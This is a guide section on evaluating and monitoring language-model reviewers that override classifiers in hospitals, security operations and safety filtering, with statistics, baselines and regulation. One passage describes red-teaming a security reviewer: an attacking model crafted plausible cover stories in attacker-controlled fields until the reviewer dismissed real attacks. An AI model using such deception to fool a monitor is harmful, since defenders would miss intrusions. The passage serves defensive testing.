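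CISA and its partners also warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it. Calling a person is a safe default only if that person still practises operating the plant by hand.

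## Testing the system and watching it in use

A reviewer that does well alone can still make the whole system worse, because the result also depends on the trigger, the combining rule and the defaults. The final test therefore has to run the complete system on labelled cases that played no part in its design:

1. Before seeing any results, write down the alarm rule, the defaults and the main measure of success.
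2. Run the system and record both the classifier's decision and the final one for every reviewed case.
3. Count corrected and introduced errors, separately for positive and negative cases.
4. Run simpler alternatives on the same cases.
5. Check whether the differences could be chance.
6. Compare groups of people, repeat the run and try to mislead the reviewer.
7. Run the system in silent mode on live cases.

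The test must score each case as the live system would handle it. If the live system keeps the classifier's decision when a reply is unreadable, the test must score that decision. The plant disease study left out unreadable replies, which made one arbiter look much better than it was. The test must also apply the same alarm rule to patients with and without the disease, which the San Diego sepsis study did not do.

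The number of attacks left without an alert matters more than the number of alerts wrongly closed, because one attack can set off several alerts. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the networks of a large technology company. A detector combined weak signs of an attack into alerts, and a current model, Gemini 4, could close the alerts it judged harmless. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day but also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that contained part of an attack. Some of those attacks had other alerts that stayed open, but 12 of the 39 attacks the detector had found were left with no alert for an analyst to see.

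The labelled cases should also include kinds the designer hadn't seen when tuning the system. A later version of Canale's system found 113 of 128 attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types.

### What to compare it with

The most important baseline is the classifier alone, with its best threshold chosen on other data. In Canale's simulation, one detector without a language model found 65% of attacks with no more than one false alarm a day, although its threshold was chosen in hindsight. The later version with Gemini 4 found 61% with 5.8 false alarms a day. That version was tested on harder data, so these figures don't prove that the reviewer was unnecessary, but a stricter threshold might have provided much of the same benefit.

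Comparing triggered review with review of the same number of randomly chosen cases shows what the trigger contributes. If random review does as well, the trigger isn't selecting the cases where the reviewer helps.

Comparing the language model with a classifier that also receives the text shows whether the benefit comes from the language model or just from the text. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of sorting emergency patients into five levels of urgency. The table gives the share of patients each method sorted correctly.

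| Method | US hospital, later years | Korean patients, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without the text | 59% | 45% |
| Classifier given the patient's complaint as text | 68% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 52% |
| GPT-4o with 40 similar past cases | 68% | 72% |

At the US hospital, the classifier given the text did as well as the best language-model method. In Korea it did much worse, probably because it had trained on only 689 patients, all from another hospital, compared with 10,000 in the US test. A designer can't know which situation applies without running the comparison.

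Running the reviewer without the classifier's output also shows how much of a gain comes from the reviewer judging the case afresh. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) broke down the gain from having a second language model revise a first model's answers to science questions. For one pair of models, 14.6 of the 17.7 points gained came from the second model solving the questions from scratch.

### Is the gain more than chance?

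Both systems decide the same cases, so only the cases where one is right and the other wrong can show which is more accurate. If the reviewer made no difference to accuracy, each such case would be as likely to be a corrected error as an introduced one, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

statistic = (corrected − introduced)² / (corrected + introduced)

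The ransomware reviewer tested by Iqbal and colleagues corrected 330 errors and introduced 320, so the statistic is 10²/650, or about 0.15. It would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level, which would take a split of about 350 to 300. A statistic of 0.15 or more would turn up in about 70% of tests of a reviewer that made no difference to accuracy. The 95% interval for the reviewer's effect runs from 40 more errors to 60 fewer in 12,439 files, so the gain can't be told from zero. (Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring, as in *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), which here gives 0.12.)

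With the reviewer, the system caught more ransomware but also raised more false alarms on harmless files, and both changes are far too large to be due to chance. They cancel out only if a missed ransomware file and a false alarm are equally bad.

The test result can depend on what the reviewed system is compared with. In a sample of 1,000 patients from the invented hospital, the reviewer corrects 60 of the errors the classifier makes at its old threshold of 0.5 and introduces 6, which gives a statistic of 44. Compared with a threshold of 0.75, which cancels every alarm in the band, the reviewed system correctly classifies 30 patients that the threshold gets wrong and misclassifies 24 that it gets right, which gives a statistic of only 0.67. A test of this size would show that the reviewer beats the old threshold, but not whether it beats the better one.

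With few overrides, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 8 "fixes" and 1 "break". A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven, in either direction, 3.9% of the time.

The next table shows how many overrides a designer needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. It leaves out overrides that swap one wrong label for another.

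| True split of corrected to introduced errors | Overrides needed |
|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | About 780 |
| 60 to 40 | About 200 |
| 70 to 30 | About 50 |
| 80 to 20 | About 20 |

Many published tests are far too small to measure how often an arbiter's overrides are correct. On 252 PlantDoc photographs, the arbiter Gemma made 20 overrides, correcting 11 of the better classifier's errors and introducing 9. With so few overrides, the true share of corrections could be anywhere from 32% to 77%. Collecting 200 overrides at the same rate would take about 2,500 photographs.

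A perfect score on a few cases is also easy to overrate. After the first results, Canale sent alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 straight to analysts and let Gemini 4 close others only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. Under these rules, the model reviewed 25 detected attacks and closed none of them. On fresh simulated data, it wrongly closed 4 of 23. The combined rate is 4 in 48, or 8%. If that is the true rate, a test with 25 attacks would show none closed about one time in nine.

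Judging two systems by whether their error bars overlap can spoil the test, and so can trying many versions and reporting the best. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared systems item by item because each score was uncertain by 15 to 25 points either way. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compared four pairs of models on the same 546 cases. In one pair, 17 cases were classified correctly only by the first model and 6 only by the second. That difference is significant alone (p = 0.035) but not after correcting for four comparisons (p = 0.10).

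The test also assumes that cases are independent. Ten hourly scores from one patient are closer to one case than to ten.

### Groups, repeats and attackers

A reviewer can reduce errors overall while increasing them in one group, so the table of corrected and introduced errors needs a version for each group. A group with 5% of the patients may have only 10 of 200 overrides, which is too few to judge reliably. The designer can learn more from the same records, even without known outcomes, by changing only the patient's sex or race in the text and checking whether the reviewer's verdict changes.

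Lee and colleagues checked for bias using real emergency records, writing 12 versions of each patient's record (two sexes and six racial groups) for a total of 2,280. They tested seven models, all now old. On a scale where 1 is most urgent, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and white men 3.05, a gap of two-thirds of a triage level between patients with identical symptoms. The gap shrank to about a quarter of a level when the model reasoned step by step. Lee and colleagues report significant bias in every model, but their results show none for o3-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

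These models assigned the urgency themselves, so no one has tested how such a bias affects overrides. Swapping labels also can't reveal differences in how doctors write about different patients. The table of real errors by group is the only check on those differences.

Verdicts can change from run to run even when the totals are nearly stable. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in the next, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. Setting a model's temperature to zero, which is meant to remove randomness, doesn't guarantee a stable verdict. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite repeated all 169 of its verdicts in Canale's test at that setting, but Gemini 4 did not. A designer should run the test set several times and report how many final decisions change. In McNemar's test,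 three runs of the same 200 overrides still count as 200, not 600.

If someone could gain from a wrong verdict, the test also needs an attacker who can try repeatedly. Canale had a language model write text for the fields that an intruder controls, such as a file path or the stated reason for a request. The attacking model saw only the reviewer's verdict and could then revise its text. As the reviewer, Flash-Lite dismissed 22% of the attacks it had not already dismissed after one attempt and 56% within eight. For Gemini 4, the figure was 17% after one attempt and still 17% after four. Cover stories worked, such as a claim that an engineering team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair, but plain instructions such as "classify as benign" rarely did. Telling the reviewer to ignore instructions in the data therefore does not protect it against plausible lies.

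### Silent mode

Stored cases are tidier than live ones. Running the system on live cases in silent mode, where it logs the reviewer's changes without applying them, shows how often notes are missing, how long answers take at busy times, and how many cases fall in the band.

Silent mode should last until there are enough overrides to judge. The San Diego hospitals needed to call their reviewer about ten times a day. If it changed half of the decisions, collecting 200 overrides would take 40 days, roughly the length of their silent test. The outcomes may take longer to become known.

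### What to watch after release

| Quantity | If it rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases reviewed | The classifier's data may have changed | Scores may have moved out of the band, or the trigger may be broken |
| Share of reviews that end in an override | The classifier may be getting worse, or the reviewer may have changed | The reviewer may be following the classifier, or its documents may be missing |
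| Share of overrides that cancel alarms | More false alarms may be arriving, or the reviewer may have become more lenient | The reviewer may have become more cautious |
| Share of checked overrides that prove right | The review is becoming more useful | The reviewer is introducing more errors |
| Share of answers that are late or unusable | The service, prompt or output format may have changed | Usually good news, unless the program has stopped recording failures |

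The override rate in a small system will vary widely by chance. With 70 reviews a week and a normal override rate of 55%, a rate anywhere from 43% to 67% in one week is unremarkable.

The share of cases that a system blocks is a poor warning sign because, as Sandoval and Topcu point out, harmful content that a safety classifier wrongly passes doesn't change the number of blocked items. A monitor built on their separate error predictors for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts can detect such content without labels. They added unfamiliar kinds of harmful content to simulated traffic checked by Llama Guard 3, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. By then, though, the new content typically made up 11.5% of the traffic.

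When the alarm goes off, people label fresh cases for an audit. The system's error predictor learns from some of these cases, and the repaired system goes back into use only if it passes a test on others. To pass, it must catch nearly as much harmful content as it did before the change and block only slightly more harmless content. This worked in 79 of 100 episodes within the labelling budget and without retraining the classifier.

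### Errors that nobody sees

The share of overrides that prove right is the most useful quantity to watch. It is also the hardest to measure, because an override can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. Suppose a security team investigates every open alert but none that the language model has closed. The team will soon find the false alarms left open but may miss attacks behind the closed alerts. Its log would then show almost no wrongly closed alerts, however many there were.

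Treatment can also make a correct alarm look false, much as closer supervision can make a correct risk rating look wrong. If antibiotics given after an alarm prevent sepsis, a classifier retrained on the records could learn to stop flagging the patients its alarms helped most.

The remedy is to send a random sample of cases to someone who doesn't know what the classifier or the reviewer decided. The sample should include overrides, confirmed decisions and cases that skipped review. In the invented hospital, the reviewer cancelled 660 alarms, 60 of them for patients with sepsis. Checking 100 of the 660 at random would find about nine of the sepsis cases. From that, the designer could conclude only that the total was between about 30 and 110, but without the sample there would be no estimate.

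The cases that staff question are not an adequate test of the system, because staff mostly question decisions that look odd. A second language model is not an adequate check either, because language models tend to share errors. Where either decision would be acceptable, the system can also keep the classifier's decision in a small random share of the cases it would have overridden. Comparing the outcomes of these cases with those of overridden cases then shows what the overrides achieve.

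### Turning stable decisions into rules

If checks keep confirming the same kind of override, a fixed rule can replace the language model for those cases. In June 2026, Meta described such a system, which classifies the company's stored data so that other software can apply the right privacy rules. A field called "age", for example, may hold a person's age or the time left before a temporary file expires. Fixed rules settle about 85% of cases within milliseconds, and a language model handles the rest. The model takes seconds and uses about 400 times as much computing per case, so it must account for nearly all of the system's computing.

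A pattern in the language model's decisions becomes a rule in stages:

1. Software looks for a pattern that fits past labels. A rule that combines several fields needs at least ten examples and must be right on 95% of them.
2. The candidate must pass a test on held-out cases that people have labelled.
3. It runs in silent mode on live cases.
4. A person approves it if it could reduce the protection of sensitive data.
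5. The rule goes into use under a version number, and Meta withdraws or revises it if its quality falls.

Meta always tracks the share of cases that rules settle together with accuracy. One broad rule raised that share but missed more sensitive data, and Meta found the problem in silent mode, before the rule took effect. At another point, the share stopped rising even though the number of rules kept growing, because a software fault was sending cases that matched a rule to the language model anyway.

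Every night the system samples recent decisions and compares them with labels reviewed by people. Meta learned from one round of changes why those labels must come from people. The changes seemed to improve the system when scored against the same model's earlier answers, but comparison with human labels showed that the system had drifted away from the policy. Meta's extra check, a vote among three prompts, is weaker than it looks because all three go to the same language model.

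The log records which version of the rules, prompt and context produced each decision, so engineers can reconstruct an old decision without calling the model again. Meta gives no accuracy figures, so its account is better evidence that the method is practical than that it reduces errors.

The ward in the earlier example could do the same with "oxygen sensor detached". If independent checks showed that the reviewer was right nearly every time it cancelled an alarm for that reason, a rule could detect the phrase, check that it was current and not negated, and prompt a nurse to reattach the sensor. The rule would be faster than the reviewer and would always give the same answer for the same input. That answer could become wrong if the ward changed its sensors or its wording, so the rule would need the same random checks as the reviewer.

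### A new language model makes a new system

Canale tried several reviewers in the restricted system, on the same simulated data, and their errors differed widely.

| Reviewer | False alarms a day | Attacks lost, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11.1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on past alerts once | 2.2 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on them twice | 10.2 | 0 |

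An operator who looked only at false alarms would have chosen the model that lost 15 attacks. After a second pass through the same training data, that model lost none.

The old test results therefore don't carry over to a new model, even a more capable one. The designer should run the old and new reviewers on the same cases, apply McNemar's test to the differences and return to silent mode. The designer should do the same after changing the prompt, document search or classifier. In one simulation with Gemini 4 as the reviewer, the share of attacks that survived review rose from 37% to 67% when Canale improved the detector, at the same number of false alarms.

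A provider may also change a model without changing its name. Operators should request a fixed version where one is available and rerun a stored set of cases every week or so. If more verdicts change than usually do when the same model is rerun, the model has probably changed.

Canale's study is one of the few to test a current model in this role, but it ran Gemini 4 at a low reasoning setting on simulated attacks. Designers who use a leading model of late 2026 will find little published evidence about its overrides and will have to collect their own.

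### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and some systems used in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. These systems must log events automatically, and the people who oversee them must be able to disregard or reverse their output. A substantial modification that the original assessment didn't foresee requires a new assessment, and replacing the language model could well count as such a modification. The duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but according to Leaseurope, a trade federation, they now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products.

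The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them, also affects testing. It lets more organisations process sensitive data such as race to detect bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. It also narrows the term "safety component", which helps decide whether a system is high-risk. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A reviewer that can cancel gas alarms would probably qualify, while one that only saves energy would not.

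In the United States, the clearest rules for medical devices cover changes to a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a manufacturer's plan for future updates in advance, and the manufacturer then needs no new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Broader guidance on managing AI devices after release has been a draft since January 2025, and the FDA hopes to finish it in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

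Rules for language models in medical devices are at an earlier stage. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper to request feedback on how to assess and monitor such devices. According to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, a summary by the law firm Katten, manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own product.
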